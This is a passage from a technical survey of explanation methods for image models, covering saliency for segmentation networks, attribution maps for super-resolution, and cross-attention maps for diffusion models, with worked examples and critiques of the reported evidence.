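EAGLE's deletion score over all words is still 0.46, so the words keep an average probability of nearly one half as the image is removed. The score drops to 0.30 for the sensitive words, as expected if many of the others can be predicted from the text. EAGLE takes about seven minutes per explanation, but it uses 17.7 gigabytes of graphics memory, compared with 96.9 for iGOS++.

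As with LiMA, the search optimises something close to the insertion and deletion tests. Chen and colleagues also checked whether the highest-scoring point for an object's name fell on the object. On this test, EAGLE beat TAM, a method based on the model's internal activations, by 36% using boxes around the objects and by 43% using outlines. This test doesn't resemble the search objective, but it measures location rather than faithfulness.

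Chen and colleagues also studied hallucinated objects, which a model reports although they are not in the picture. They used EAGLE to look for the regions behind wrong answers on the RePOPE benchmark, and report that removing a small set of these regions was enough to correct the model. They measure the average share of regions that must be removed before the answer changes, and the percentage of cases that can be corrected by removing no more than 10% of the regions.

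So at least some hallucinations depend on particular parts of the picture, and not only on which words usually occur together. It is less clear what in those parts caused the error. A region might resemble the missing object, or it might show something that often appears beside it, such as a table that suggests a chair. The correction could also be a side effect of damaging the picture, since a model given less of the picture may become less likely to report that an object is present. Removing equally large regions at random, and repeating the search on pictures where the object is present, would help separate these explanations.

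## Explaining the labels inside a chosen area of a segmented image

A segmentation network labels every pixel of a picture instead of giving the whole picture one class. For a street scene, its output is a map with areas marked "road", "rider" or "building", and each pixel has its own set of class scores. Tracing this output back to the input requires first choosing an area of the map, because the same input region can raise a class score in one area and lower it in another.

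Suppose a network computes the score for "rider" in two areas, A and B, from the three-region picture (3, 1, 1):

$$f_A=\max(0,\ r_1+2r_2-r_3),\qquad f_B=\max(0,\ r_1-2r_2+r_3).$$

The label's score is 4 in area A and 2 in area B. Blacking out region 2 changes these scores to 2 and 4, so region 2 supports the label in area A and suppresses it in area B. The total is 6 either way, so if the target were the sum over the whole picture, occlusion would give region 2 an attribution of zero.

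The target therefore has to come from a chosen area, such as one object. *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation* (Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues, 2019) calls this set of output pixels the request mask. Effects inside the request mask can still cancel each other out, so a smaller mask gives a more specific answer.

### Gradients from a chosen area

Grad-CAM weights each feature map by the average gradient of a class score. Vinogradova, Dibrov and Myers (2020), in *Towards Interpretable Semantic Segmentation via Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping*, adapted it to segmentation by replacing the class score with the sum of the scores $y_{ij}$ over the request mask $R$:

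$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial}{\partial A^k_{uv}}\sum_{(i,j)\in R}y_{ij}.$$

In Seg-Grad-CAM, the location of the request mask affects only the weights. For example, suppose a feature map has an activation of 5 on the left and 5 on the right, and the target depends only on the right, so the gradients are 0 and 1. Their average is 1/2, and the resulting map assigns 2.5 to both sides. Vinogradova and colleagues acknowledge that a map for one pixel can extend beyond the part of the image that could have influenced that pixel.

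*Seg-XRes-CAM* (Hasany, Petitjean and Mériaudeau) multiplies each activation by the gradient at its own position, which gives 0 and 5 in the example. It can also pool the gradients over small windows to make the map coarser. *Leveraging CAM Algorithms for Explaining Medical Semantic Segmentation* (2024) makes a similar change. The evidence for Seg-XRes-CAM is mostly visual. On sample images, its maps agreed with those of RISE, which averages random masks, better than Seg-Grad-CAM's did. But two methods can agree and both be wrong. Hasany and colleagues also note that the maps are often too fine to be sufficient regions.

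### The smallest mask that keeps the score

Grid saliency, the method of Hoyer and colleagues, looks for a sufficient region by optimising a mask, as extremal perturbations do for classifiers. The mask $M$ has values between 0 and 1, and a fill $a$, such as a plain colour, replaces whatever the mask leaves out:

$$p(x,M)=M\circ x+(1-M)\circ a,$$

where $\circ$ multiplies pixel by pixel. At each output pixel, the loss is the amount by which the score for class $c$ falls short of its original value, $\max(f_c(x)-f_c(p(x,M)),\,0)$. A higher score costs nothing. Averaging the shortfall over the request mask and adding a charge for the size of $M$ gives the objective:

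$$M^*=\arg\min_M\ \lambda\|M\|_1+\frac{\big\|R\circ\max\big(f_c(x)-f_c(p(x,M)),\,0\big)\big\|_1}{\|R\|_1}.$$

Pixels outside $R$ don't appear in the second term, so the mask is free to ruin every other label in the picture.

The most important region for an object's label is often the object itself, which tells a user little. Hoyer and colleagues therefore also search only the surroundings. They replace the plain fill with a picture that keeps the object and blanks out the rest:

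$$p_{\text{context}}(x,R,M)=M\circ x+(1-M)\circ\big(R\circ x+(1-R)\circ a\big).$$

An empty mask now leaves the object on a blank background, and the search adds only what the object's own pixels can't supply.

The search minimizes a formula that balances mask size against score, so the chosen mask may not preserve the full score. Suppose the mask has 4 by 4 cells, λ = 0.05, and the average "rider" score is 0.95 in the photograph and 0.60 for the rider alone. The empty mask then has a value of 0.35. If adding one cell on the bicycle raises the score to 0.93, the value falls to 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07. A second cell that restored the last 0.02 would raise the value to 0.10, so the search should stop at one cell. If the rider alone had scored 0.92, the empty mask would have been best, with a value of 0.03.

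Hoyer and colleagues take an empty mask to mean that the network can label the object without its surroundings. That is correct, but the surroundings may also have been enough to produce the label if the object had been hard to recognise. The context mask can't show this redundancy because it always keeps the object.

### Digits tied to a background texture

Hoyer and colleagues tested whether the maps identify context that a network really uses by building known associations into the training data, an approach that also works for classifiers. They made grey images of 64 by 64 pixels, each with a textured handwritten digit on a background with one texture in the upper half and another in the lower. In the biased training sets, one digit always appeared with a particular background texture, in either half. That texture never appeared with other digits in the strongly biased sets but sometimes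 did in the weakly biased ones. They paired each of the ten digits with five textures and repeated each of the 50 combinations with five random seeds.

They first checked that the networks had learned the association. On images where textures and digits were unrelated, the networks segmented the biased digit less accurately than a network trained without bias did. Hoyer and colleagues then measured how much of the background each context map marked (detection), and what share of the marked background lay in the half $C_{\text{bias}}$ with the planted texture (localisation):

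$$\text{localisation}=\frac{\|C_{\text{bias}}\circ M\|_1}{\|C\circ M\|_1},$$

where $C$ is the whole background. A map that ignored the texture would score about 0.5.

Grid saliency scored above 0.9 for both strong and weak bias. The plain gradient, gradients averaged over noisy copies and integrated gradients all scored near 0.5. Integrated gradients detected the bias by marking more background for the biased digit, but they also marked a lot of background for the other digits. A user would have to choose a threshold carefully to tell the biased digit from the others, especially when the bias is weak.

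The result for integrated gradients applies only to the version tested, which averages the gradients along the path and takes absolute values without first multiplying by the change in each pixel. Its scores therefore don't add up to the change in output, and they don't distinguish positive from negative evidence. The original method might have done better or worse.

Grid saliency's context maps also missed one effect of the bias. Tying a texture to the digit 9 made the network less accurate on 4s in the unbiased images, probably because the texture counted as evidence for a 9. Hoyer and colleagues explain that the maps missed this because the method searches only for context that supports a label, and here the texture worked against the correct one.

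### Bicycles near riders

Hoyer and colleagues then applied the context search to 500 street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset. They calculated what share of the saliency around a request area fell on each kind of object. For riders, bicycles made up a larger share of the saliency than of a plain band drawn around the object, while roads, vegetation and buildings made up smaller shares. The maps therefore reflect more than which objects are nearby.

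They also compared correct labels with mistakes, where "person" is the dataset's label for pedestrians:

| True class | Network's label | Share on bicycles | Share on buildings | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rider | Rider | 22% | 11% | 160 |
| Rider | Person | 10% | 24% | 67 |
| Person | Person | 3% | 22% | 217 |
| Person | Rider | 18% | 13% | 45 |

The search preserves the label that the network gave, so for a rider mislabelled as "person" it looks for context that supports "person". A bicycle would provide little such support even if the network had detected it, so a low bicycle share doesn't show that the network made the mistake because it overlooked the bicycle. The bicycle share does follow the network's label, at 22% and 18% for "rider" and 10% and 3% for "person". Finding out why the network didn't choose "rider" would require explaining the "rider" score in the same area. The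 bicycles may also have been less visible in the photographs of mislabelled riders, which the shares don't measure.

Hoyer and colleagues also excluded small areas, areas that needed no context, and searches that failed to restore about 90% of the score. The shares therefore describe only larger areas where context mattered and the search succeeded. Some of the other comparisons use very few images, such as the one for cars mistaken for motorcycles, which has eight.

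Removing the context is a more direct way to explain a mistake. In one photograph, a network labelled a cow on a road as a horse, and the context map highlighted part of the surroundings. When Hoyer and colleagues removed the context, the network labelled the cow correctly. This shows that the surroundings caused the error in that picture, but not how often surroundings cause errors in other pictures.

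### Growing a region outward from the object

*MiSuRe is all you need to explain your image segmentation* (Hasany, Mériaudeau and Petitjean, 2024) allows the search to remove parts of the object too. MiSuRe, short for "minimally sufficient region", starts with the pixels that the network assigned to the class and blacks out the rest. If the new segmentation has a Dice overlap with the original of 0.9 or less, the method widens the region by a few pixels and repeats the test. Once the overlap exceeds 0.9, a second stage optimises the mask to remove any pixels that aren't needed to preserve the segmentation.

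The table gives average results for everyday photographs and for abdominal CT scans segmented by a U-Net. "Relative size" is the area of the map divided by the area of the object. Seg-Grad-CAM and RISE require a threshold to turn a map into a region, and their results here are for the lower of the two thresholds tested.

| Method | Dice, photographs | Relative size, photographs | Dice, CT scans | Relative size, CT scans |
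|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seg-Grad-CAM | 0.693 | 5.47 | 0.431 | 254 |
| RISE | 0.883 | 9.20 | 0.935 | 319 |
| MiSuRe | 0.810 | 0.22 | 0.797 | 11.4 |

MiSuRe's regions are by far the smallest. In the photographs they cover about a fifth of the object, often just its outline. On CT scans they are over eleven times the object's size. Hasany and colleagues suggest this may be because organs have much the same texture as their surroundings.

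However, the final Dice scores of 0.810 and 0.797 are below the 0.9 that the first stage requires. The second stage has no such threshold and gives up some overlap for a smaller mask, so many of the final regions aren't sufficient by the method's own initial standard. The black fill may also raise the scores, because a region cut out along the object's border has the object's silhouette, which a network could segment without recognising anything inside it. Starting from a shape other than the predicted one would show how much of the overlap comes from the silhouette.

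### Replacing one patch at a time

*Leveraging Causal Reasoning Method for Explaining Medical Image Segmentation Models* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents PdCR (Perturbation-driven Causal Reasoning), a method that looks for both regions that improve a segmentation and regions that make it worse. Grid saliency and MiSuRe are not designed to find the harmful regions. PdCR replaces each patch with one cut at random from other images in the same dataset. The researchers avoid the usual fills because blurring barely changes smooth skin, and blacking out an already black corner changes nothing.

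The procedure begins with a request area of 32 by 32 pixels. It replaces one 8 by 8 patch $i$ outside that area, runs the network, and records the change in the Dice overlap $D$ inside the area. The average over 50 replacements $b_t$ is the patch's score:

$$\text{ATE}_i=\frac{1}{50}\sum_{t=1}^{50}\Big[D\big(f(x_{[i\leftarrow b_t]})\big)-D\big(f(x)\big)\Big].$$

ATE stands for average treatment effect, the term used in medicine and economics for the average difference an intervention makes. A negative value means replacing the patch reduced the overlap, so the original patch was helpful. A positive value means the original patch was harmful.

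PdCR must measure overlap with an expert's outline, because a prediction overlaps perfectly with itself and no replacement could increase that overlap. It therefore explains the labels' accuracy, whereas grid saliency explains the labels themselves. If the network labels an area wrongly, PdCR counts a patch that supports the wrong label as harmful.

An image of 256 by 256 pixels has 1,008 patches outside the request area, and testing them all fully would take 50,400 runs of the network. To save time, PdCR first tries three replacements per patch and scores the patch zero if all three change the overlap by less than 0.02. For a U-Net on skin images, this eliminated about 71% of the patches and reduced the work to roughly 18,000 runs. This shortcut can also eliminate a patch that matters only for certain replacements, if the first three include none of those replacements.

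Jiang and colleagues applied PdCR to 12 networks on photographs of skin lesions and retinal blood vessels. Some of the maps matched how the networks process images. Swin-Unet, which processes an image in windows, had block-shaped maps, and VM-UNet, which scans line by line, had maps that followed rows and columns. This is encouraging because the patterns come from the networks' design rather than from human expectations about lesions. But the comparison is only visual, and Jiang and colleagues note that the other methods also picked up some of these patterns.

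### Whether harmful patches are as common as helpful ones

On skin lesions, an average of 25.4% of patches were helpful and 25.7% were harmful across the 12 networks. On blood vessels, the averages were 20.6% and 18.9%. Jiang and colleagues conclude that misleading patterns are more widespread in segmentation than people commonly recognise. They add that a patch may harm one area but help another, as region 2 does in the example with areas A and B.

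Random variation could produce a similar balance. Suppose replacing a patch raises the overlap by 0.03 half the time and lowers it by 0.03 the other half. The patch has no effect on average, but it passes the screening because every change exceeds 0.02 in size. After 50 replacements, the average will be above zero about 44% of the time, below zero 44% of the time and exactly zero the rest of the time. Among many such patches, nearly equal shares would be labeled "helpful" and "harmful". The formula doesn't test whether the final average differs reliably from zero.

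Random variation alone would tend to make the largest drop and the largest gain in overlap equal. On blood vessels, the largest drop averaged 5.5 percentage points across the networks and the largest gain 2.1, which is some evidence against a purely random explanation. On skin lesions they were much closer, at 3.4 and 3.1. Most effects on skin were between 0.02 and 0.2. If these are also percentage points, a typical "harmful" patch hardly affected the segmentation. Repeating the measurement with new replacements, and counting only the patches whose effect keeps the same sign, would give a better estimate of how common harmful patches are.

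Even a reliably harmful patch is harmful only compared with the average replacement. The replacement adds its own content and often a visible seam, since a square of one person's skin rarely matches another's. Natural patches, like black rectangles, can therefore create unfamiliar pictures.

### Whether the comparison favours PdCR

Jiang and colleagues compared the methods by perturbing the ten regions that each ranked highest. A larger score is better.

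| Method | Skin lesions | Retinal vessels |
|---|---|---|
| PdCR | 0.373 | 0.616 |
| MiSuRe | 0.153 | 0.369 |
| Seg-Grad-CAM | 0.086 | 0.046 |

PdCR also had the highest score for every one of the 12 networks on both datasets. But as with LiMA, the test closely resembles the method, since both perturb patches and measure the result. The other two methods have different aims. MiSuRe, for example, searches for a small region that preserves the prediction, and much of that region usually lies inside the object, whereas PdCR scores only the surroundings. The results show that PdCR is good at finding surrounding patches that have a large effect when altered, but not that its maps are four times as faithful as those of Seg-Grad-CAM.

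Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, found that which method did best depended on the test. They compared Seg-Grad-CAM and Seg-XRes-CAM with a simple method that masks the squares of a grid one at a time and records the drop in the class probability inside the object. The masking method did best when they deleted the top-ranked fifth of the object's pixels, a test that, like the method itself, measures the drop after masking. When they instead inserted those pixels into a blank image, Seg-Grad-CAM did best, with a gain of 0.281 against 0.097 on one collection of photographs and 0.123 against 0.031 on another. They attribute this to insertion favouring broad maps.

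A fairer test of PdCR would score its ranking by altering the image in a way that PdCR didn't, such as blurring parts of it or filling them with generated content. The digits with planted textures would be an even better test, because the responsible half of the background is known in advance.

### Patches that matter only together

PdCR replaces one patch at a time and leaves the others unchanged, although Jiang and colleagues write in their introduction that it makes concurrent perturbations. Averaging over 50 replacements reduces the influence of any single replacement, but it doesn't show what the patch would contribute if other parts of the image were missing.

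Suppose a bicycle covers 12 patches, and a network labels its rider correctly as long as it detects at least half of the bicycle. Replacing any one patch leaves 11, so the label doesn't change, and the screening gives all 12 a score of zero. A large share of "irrelevant" patches, such as the 84% for U-Net on blood vessels, may therefore include many that can substitute for one another, so that share doesn't measure how much of the image the network uses. Grid saliency would keep part of the bicycle if the rider's own pixels weren't enough for the label.

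*Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (Brioso, Sichili and colleagues, 2026) hides several regions at once. KernelSHAP fits a linear model to the outputs for many combinations of visible and hidden regions, weighted so that the coefficients approximate Shapley values. Some combinations would hide more than half of the bicycle, so its patches would share the credit equally instead of all scoring zero. But as with the two-region networks, the scores wouldn't show whether the network needed every patch or only some.

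The calculation is slow for three-dimensional scans. When Brioso and colleagues explained a network that outlines lymph nodes and the spleen on CT scans, 1,000 combinations took about an hour per scan with about nine whole organs as regions. With several hundred smaller regions, 2,000 combinations took 2 to 2.5 hours, even though the program reused earlier results for parts of the scan that hadn't changed. A scan with 300 regions has 44,850 pairs, so 2,000 combinations are far too few to measure an interaction for every pair.

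Brioso and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the rankings with the same fill and score that produced them. They also warn against using these results to compare types of region. Regular blocks scored highest on most measures, partly because some of them contained the target, and blacking out the spleen removes the label "spleen". When the score instead penalized false positives, the pattern across the organs roughly reversed. However, their formula counts only points that gain the label after masking, so the reversed map explains errors created by the masking rather than errors in the original segmentation.

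## Tracing a patch of an enhanced or generated image to its source

A super-resolution network turns a small image into a larger, sharper one. Enlarging by a factor of four in each direction gives 16 output pixels for every input pixel, so the network has to supply detail that the input does not determine. Shrinking the image is the mapping that has no inverse here. Suppose shrinking replaces each pair of neighbouring pixels with their average. The pairs (5, 5), (4, 6) and (1, 9) all become 5, and a network given only the 5 can't recover the original pair.

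*DeepSEE* (2020) points out that infinitely many sharp images are consistent with the same small one. *Explorable Super Resolution* (2019) uses one small image to generate sharp images with quite different content, but notes that most networks return only one, chosen arbitrarily. According to *PULSE* (2020), the best output under traditional training is a weighted average of the sharp images that shrink to the small image. If the pairs (1, 9) and (9, 1) are equally common in the training photographs, their average is (5, 5), which is a blur. To draw a sharp stripe, the network needs evidence about which pair is more likely, and that evidence may be elsewhere in the image, for example where the same striped wall is closer to the camera.

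### Explaining texture instead of brightness

*Interpreting Super-Resolution Networks with Local Attribution Maps* (Gu and Dong, 2020) applies integrated gradients to one patch of the output to find the input pixels that influenced it. As with segmentation, the map has to be computed for a chosen area, because a map for the whole output would cover the whole input. The paper uses patches that are hard to reconstruct, since almost any network can enlarge a flat area or a simple edge.

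The brightness of an output pixel would be a poor target. It closely follows the brightness at the same place in the input, so the map would mostly mark that place. Gu and Dong instead measure the texture in the patch with a simple detector $D$, which adds up the local changes in brightness. For a network $F$ and a path $\gamma$ that leads from the baseline $I'$ to the input $I$, the local attribution map (LAM) gives input pixel $i$ the score

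$$\text{LAM}_i=\int_0^1\frac{\partial D\big(F(\gamma(\alpha))\big)}{\partial\gamma(\alpha)_i}\,\frac{\partial\gamma(\alpha)_i}{\partial\alpha}\,d\alpha,\qquad \gamma(\alpha)=\omega(\sigma-\alpha\sigma)\otimes I.$$

Here $\omega(\sigma)\otimes I$ is the input after a Gaussian blur of width $\sigma$. The path starts at a blurred copy of the input and gradually sharpens it. Gu and Dong find that 100 steps along the path are enough. By completeness, the scores should add up to $D(F(I))-D(F(I'))$, so their sum can be used to check the calculation.

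A black baseline works badly because overall brightness changes the scores even when it doesn't affect the texture. Suppose an input has two pixels with brightness 6 and 4, and the texture in the output equals their difference, 2. With black as the baseline, the scores are 6 and −4. If both pixels become brighter by 100, the texture is still 2, but the scores are 106 and −104. With a blurred baseline, where both pixels are set to their average, the scores are 1 and 1 at either brightness. Equal scores make sense because both pixels differ from the average by the same amount.

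In real networks, a black baseline has the further disadvantage that dimming a picture weakens its edges without removing them, so a dark image doesn't represent the absence of texture. Gu and Dong found that the gradients saturate along the path from black, and that the straight path weights them all equally. On the blurring path, the texture in the output rises sharply over a short stretch where the input also changes fastest, so that stretch dominates the scores.

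### The diffusion index and 48 networks

Gu and Dong summarise each map with a diffusion index. They start from the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, and apply it to the absolute scores $g_i$ of the $n$ input pixels, with mean $\bar g$:

$$G=\frac{\sum_i\sum_j|g_i-g_j|}{2n^2\bar g},\qquad DI=(1-G)\times100.$$

If 10% of the pixels share the attribution equally and the rest score zero, the index is 10. A higher index means the attribution is spread over more pixels. The index doesn't depend on where those pixels are, so 100 pixels next to the patch count the same as 100 scattered across the image.

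The study covered 48 networks, 18 from the literature and 30 that varied the width and depth of two designs, FSRCNN and EDSR. Gu and Dong selected 150 image sections, from over 30,000, on which the networks did badly and differed widely. They measured quality by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which rises by 10 decibels (dB) for every tenfold drop in mean squared error. The correlation between the logarithm of the diffusion index and PSNR was above 0.8.

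Using more pixels may not have caused the better results. Most of the networks were versions of only two designs, and extra depth raised both the index and PSNR in each. Depth could also have improved the output in other ways. The results for ten of the published networks are less uniform. The receptive field in the table is the area of the input that can influence an output pixel.

| Network | Receptive field | Diffusion index | PSNR (dB) |
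|---|---|---|---|
| FSRCNN | 17 × 17 | 0.80 | 20.30 |
| CARN | 45 × 45 | 1.81 | 21.27 |
| EDSR | 75 × 75 | 2.98 | 20.96 |
| MSRN | 107 × 107 | 3.19 | 21.39 |
| RFDN | whole image | 13.21 | 21.40 |
| RNAN | whole image | 13.24 | 21.91 |
| RRDBNet | 703 × 703 | 13.42 | 20.96 |
| IMDN | whole image | 14.64 | 21.23 |
| RCAN | whole image | 16.60 | 22.20 |
| SAN | whole image | 18.64 | 22.55 |

EDSR and RRDBNet have the same PSNR, although RRDBNet's index is 4.5 times as high. CARN has a higher PSNR than both, with an index below 2. Across these ten networks, the correlation between PSNR and the logarithm of the index is about 0.71, and it drops to about 0.52 without FSRCNN, the weakest network. Gu and Dong show an image for which the networks SAN and DRLN used wide areas of the input but reconstructed the wrong texture. The map can't show such errors because the detector measures how much texture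 a patch contains, and stripes that slant the wrong way contain as much texture as correct ones.

The correlation also failed for a newer kind of network, the transformer. In *Activating More Pixels in Image Super-Resolution Transformer*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2022) found that the transformer SwinIR reconstructs images better on average than RCAN but doesn't draw on more pixels. In *HAT* (2023), a longer version of the work, they say that this contradicts Gu and Dong's conclusion, which came mainly from convolutional networks.

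"Activating More Pixels in Image Super-Resolution Transformer" suggests that SwinIR would benefit from using more of the image. SwinIR compares pixels within windows, and enlarging these from 8 by 8 to 16 by 16 raised PSNR by 0.36 dB on photographs of buildings, but by only 0.03 dB on a more general collection. This is better evidence than a correlation across networks, because the rest of the design stayed the same. The larger gain on buildings also fits Gu and Dong's finding that networks draw on wide areas for regular stripes and grids, but hardly do so for people and animals.

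A high diffusion index shows only that the attribution is spread out, and RRDBNet had a high index but no higher PSNR than EDSR. Newer papers still present a wide map as a merit in itself. *UCAN* (2026) uses local attribution maps to argue that its network produces better images because it takes in broader context. *HIMOSA* (2025) interprets its higher diffusion index as a better ability to focus on meaningful context.

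### Detail that comes from the weights

By completeness, the scores add up to all the texture the output gains when the input changes from blurred to sharp, whether that detail comes from the input or from what the network learned in training.

In the earlier example, the pixels of brightness 6 and 4 each had a score of 1. Suppose a second network has learned that faint stripes in small photographs usually come from strong stripes in sharp ones, so it multiplies the contrast by five. The texture is now 10, and each pixel has a score of 5. Four fifths of the texture exists only because of the learned multiplier, but the scores assign all of it to the two pixels. Gu and Dong rescale each map before displaying it, so the maps for the two networks would look identical.

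If a network instead drew the same stripes on every image, blurred or sharp, the texture would be the same at both ends of the path and the scores would add up to zero. Learned detail therefore never receives a separate score. It is either attributed to the input pixels that triggered it or cancels out of the total.

The output can be split into a part that the input determines and a part that it doesn't. *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* (2020) does this for scans reconstructed from incomplete measurements. In the averaging example, the output pair (1, 9) is the sum of (5, 5) and (−4, 4). The input pixel of 5 determines the first part, while shrinking removes the second, which the paper would call the null component. A texture detector applied to this pair responds only to (−4, 4), so the attribution map would explain only the part that the input pixel doesn't determine.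 Coarser textures survive shrinking, so they are less of a problem.

One can compute the null component of an output knowing only how the image was shrunk, but checking whether it is correct requires the true image. Splitting the output this way also doesn't show whether the network took the detail from another part of the input or from its training. If two networks trained on different photographs are given the same input, any detail that differs between their outputs cannot come from the input alone.

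The attribution is true in all of these cases. Changing the two pixels would change the stripes, for example. But the attribution identifies what triggered the texture, which a reader can easily mistake for where the texture came from.

### Separating helpful regions from harmful ones

A region can cause the network to produce texture and still make the result worse. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Low-level Vision Models with Causal Effect Maps*, therefore measure how each region affects the accuracy of a chosen output area. The procedure is almost the same as in PdCR, the later method for segmentation, but each patch's score in the causal effect map is the average loss of PSNR when other patches replace it. The score is positive if the original patch helped and negative if it made the result worse. For image restoration, each replacement must also have the same flaws as the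 input, such as the same level of noise. Otherwise, the network may respond to the change in flaws instead of the change in content.

A full map uses 500 replacements for each of 1,024 patches, or 512,000 runs of the network. Hu and colleagues save time with the same kind of screening as in PdCR, here with a threshold of 0.01 dB. This takes 4.9% of the runs, and the resulting maps have an average similarity of 82.6% to the full ones. These are the results for super-resolution on Gu and Dong's 150 images:

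| Network | Helpful patches | Harmful patches | No effect | Average range of effects (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCAN | 31.1% | 21.4% | 47.6% | −0.31 to 1.17 |
| HAT | 27.8% | 24.6% | 47.6% | −0.21 to 0.97 |
| SAN | 27.5% | 24.4% | 48.1% | −0.29 to 1.40 |
| DRLN | 23.5% | 27.8% | 48.7% | −0.21 to 1.16 |
| SwinIR | 22.9% | 18.8% | 58.4% | −0.28 to 1.04 |
| EDSR | 7.9% | 3.4% | 88.7% | −0.24 to 0.91 |
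| SRCNN | 3.1% | 0.1% | 96.8% | −0.02 to 0.30 |

Networks that use more of the image tend to have more patches of both kinds. Hu and colleagues conclude that these networks are also easier to mislead.

Some of the "harmful" patches may be due to chance. As with PdCR, the method doesn't test whether an average effect differs reliably from zero, and 0.01 dB is a change of only about 0.2% in the squared error. Taking the replacements from a second photo collection gave similar percentages, with 19.9% harmful patches for SwinIR. But chance would also produce similar percentages, even if different patches were "harmful" in each run. Hu and colleagues show agreement between the maps themselves only for selected examples. When they took the replacements from the input image, the maps were completely different, so the choice of baseline matters here too.

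The largest effects are harder to attribute to chance. In one image, the most harmful patch lowered PSNR by 4.98 dB for SAN and 3.43 dB for RCAN, but by only 0.31 dB for SwinIR. Hu and colleagues then adjusted a single pixel in RCAN's most harmful patch, using the true image as a guide, which raised PSNR in the chosen area by 5.13 dB and corrected the texture. One pixel outside the area can therefore control the texture within it. This doesn't prove that the pixel's original value caused the error, because 2,000 steps of optimisation may have found a value that cancels an error from elsewhere.

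The network's design probably explains this. RCAN averages each feature map over the entire image and uses the result to rescale its features, so any pixel can affect every part of the output. When Hu and colleagues averaged over 16 by 16 areas instead, the largest harmful effect shrank considerably.

Using a large area of the image can help or harm the same network. In one example in *HAT*, RCAN uses a large area with many helpful patches, while SwinIR uses a smaller area and produces the wrong texture. In another, RCAN uses almost the entire image, including many harmful patches, and SwinIR, not RCAN, produces the right texture. Chen and colleagues conclude that performance depends mainly on how well a network uses the area around the patch, and that distant information is crucial only in some cases.

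How much of the image a network uses also depends on its task. About 42% of patches affected the chosen area when SwinIR enlarged images, but only about 7% did when it removed noise. The lower figure is plausible because the area's own pixels still contain some of the detail beneath the noise. However, the replacements had the same noise level as the input, so the map would miss any use of distant patches to estimate that level. Hu and colleagues trained networks to enlarge images, remove noise and remove rain together. These networks relied mostly on nearby patches even when enlarging, and image quality fell more for enlarging than for the other two tasks.

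Hu and colleagues describe local attribution maps as showing correlation and their own causal effect maps as showing causation. This exaggerates the difference, because the gradients in a local attribution map also describe how the network responds when its input changes. The more important difference is that a local attribution map explains the amount of texture in the output, while a causal effect map explains the output's accuracy. A patch that triggers stripes in the wrong direction can therefore score high in the first and count as harmful in the second. Measuring accuracy requires the true sharp image, which someone enlarging an old photograph doesn't have.

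### Tracing between a reference image and a generated one

Diffusion models produce an image by starting with random noise and removing some of it at each of several dozen steps. A reference image can guide this process. In virtual try-on, for example, the reference shows a shirt and the model generates a picture of a person wearing it. *I2AM* (Park and Jang, 2025) maps which parts of the generated image depend on the reference and which parts of the reference influence the generated image.

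Their maps come from cross-attention, the operation that passes features from the reference to the generated image. For generated patch $i$ and reference patch $j$, the network computes a matching score $s_{ij}$ and converts it into a weight:

$$w_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}.$$

Each generated patch receives a mixture of the reference patches' features, in proportion to its weights, which add up to 1. Averaging the weights over all generated patches gives a map of the average weight on each patch of the reference image. I2AM adds up these maps over the denoising steps, the network's layers and its attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention operation. It then rescales the result to between 0 and 1 and hides values of 0.4 or less.

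Averaging over the whole generated image can hide details. In one try-on example, the map of the shirt seemed to leave out its logo. When Park and Jang used only the weights for the generated patches containing the logo, the map highlighted the logo on the reference shirt.

The map of the generated image is harder to justify. Since the weights of every generated patch add up to 1, all parts of the image would seem to depend equally on the reference. Park and Jang therefore reverse the normalisation and make the weights for each reference patch add up to 1 over the generated patches:

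$$v_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{kj}}}.$$

The network never uses these reversed weights to generate the image. Suppose there are two generated patches and two reference patches. In model B, the values of $e^{s}$ for the second generated patch are ten times as large as in model A:

| | Model A, patch 1 | Model A, patch 2 | Model B, patch 1 | Model B, patch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values of $e^s$ | 9 and 1 | 3 and 1 | 9 and 1 | 30 and 10 |
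| Weights the network uses | 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.75 and 0.25 |
| Average reversed weight | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.16 | 0.84 |

Both models mix the reference patches in the same proportions, so if they are otherwise identical they generate the same image. But the maps show the reference mainly influencing patch 1 in model A and patch 2 in model B. As with the deconvnet, models that compute the same function can have different explanations. The example doesn't show how large this effect is in trained models.

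Park and Jang tested whether the maps locate objects in images from Paint-by-Example, a model that inserts a reference object into a scene. Boxes drawn from the maps had an average overlap of 0.242 with the true boxes, compared with 0.203 for random boxes covering 10% to 30% of the image. The maps therefore locate the object only somewhat better than random guessing.

They also propose a score that rewards attention inside the area to be filled and penalises attention outside it. They report a clear relationship between this score and image quality across four try-on models. But the model with the lowest score, DCI-VTON, had the second-best result on LPIPS, a measure of perceptual similarity, so the evidence for the relationship is weak.

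### Noise, prompts and a missing intervention

A map of the reference image leaves out some causes of a generated image, including the random noise that generation starts from. Suppose that with one noise pattern, a model draws a logo only if the reference shirt has one, while with another it draws a logo either way. The reference logo's effect is then 1 with the first pattern and 0 with the second, and the average of one half describes neither image. Explaining a particular image therefore requires keeping its noise pattern fixed while changing the reference. Giving the noise its own share of the attribution would require a baseline, and no pattern obviously represents the absence of noise.

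In super-resolution, the noise may also contain the input. SeeSR, a diffusion model for super-resolution, starts from

$$z_T=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}\,z_{LR}+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_T}\,\epsilon,$$

where $z_{LR}$ is an encoded version of the small image, $\epsilon$ is random noise and $\bar\alpha_T$ sets the proportions. A similar model, PASD, mixes in less of the small image. This information reaches the output without passing through cross-attention. Park and Jang suggest that this is why the early layers of both models give little attention to coarse features. A region can therefore have low attention and a strong influence.

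The prompt also affects the detail in the output. For one picture, SeeSR received the words "close-up, electronic, clean, high-resolution, 8k". Such words can favour certain kinds of detail regardless of what the small image contains, but I2AM's maps don't include a score for the words. Comparing the outputs with and without the prompt, using the same image and noise, would measure the prompt's effect.

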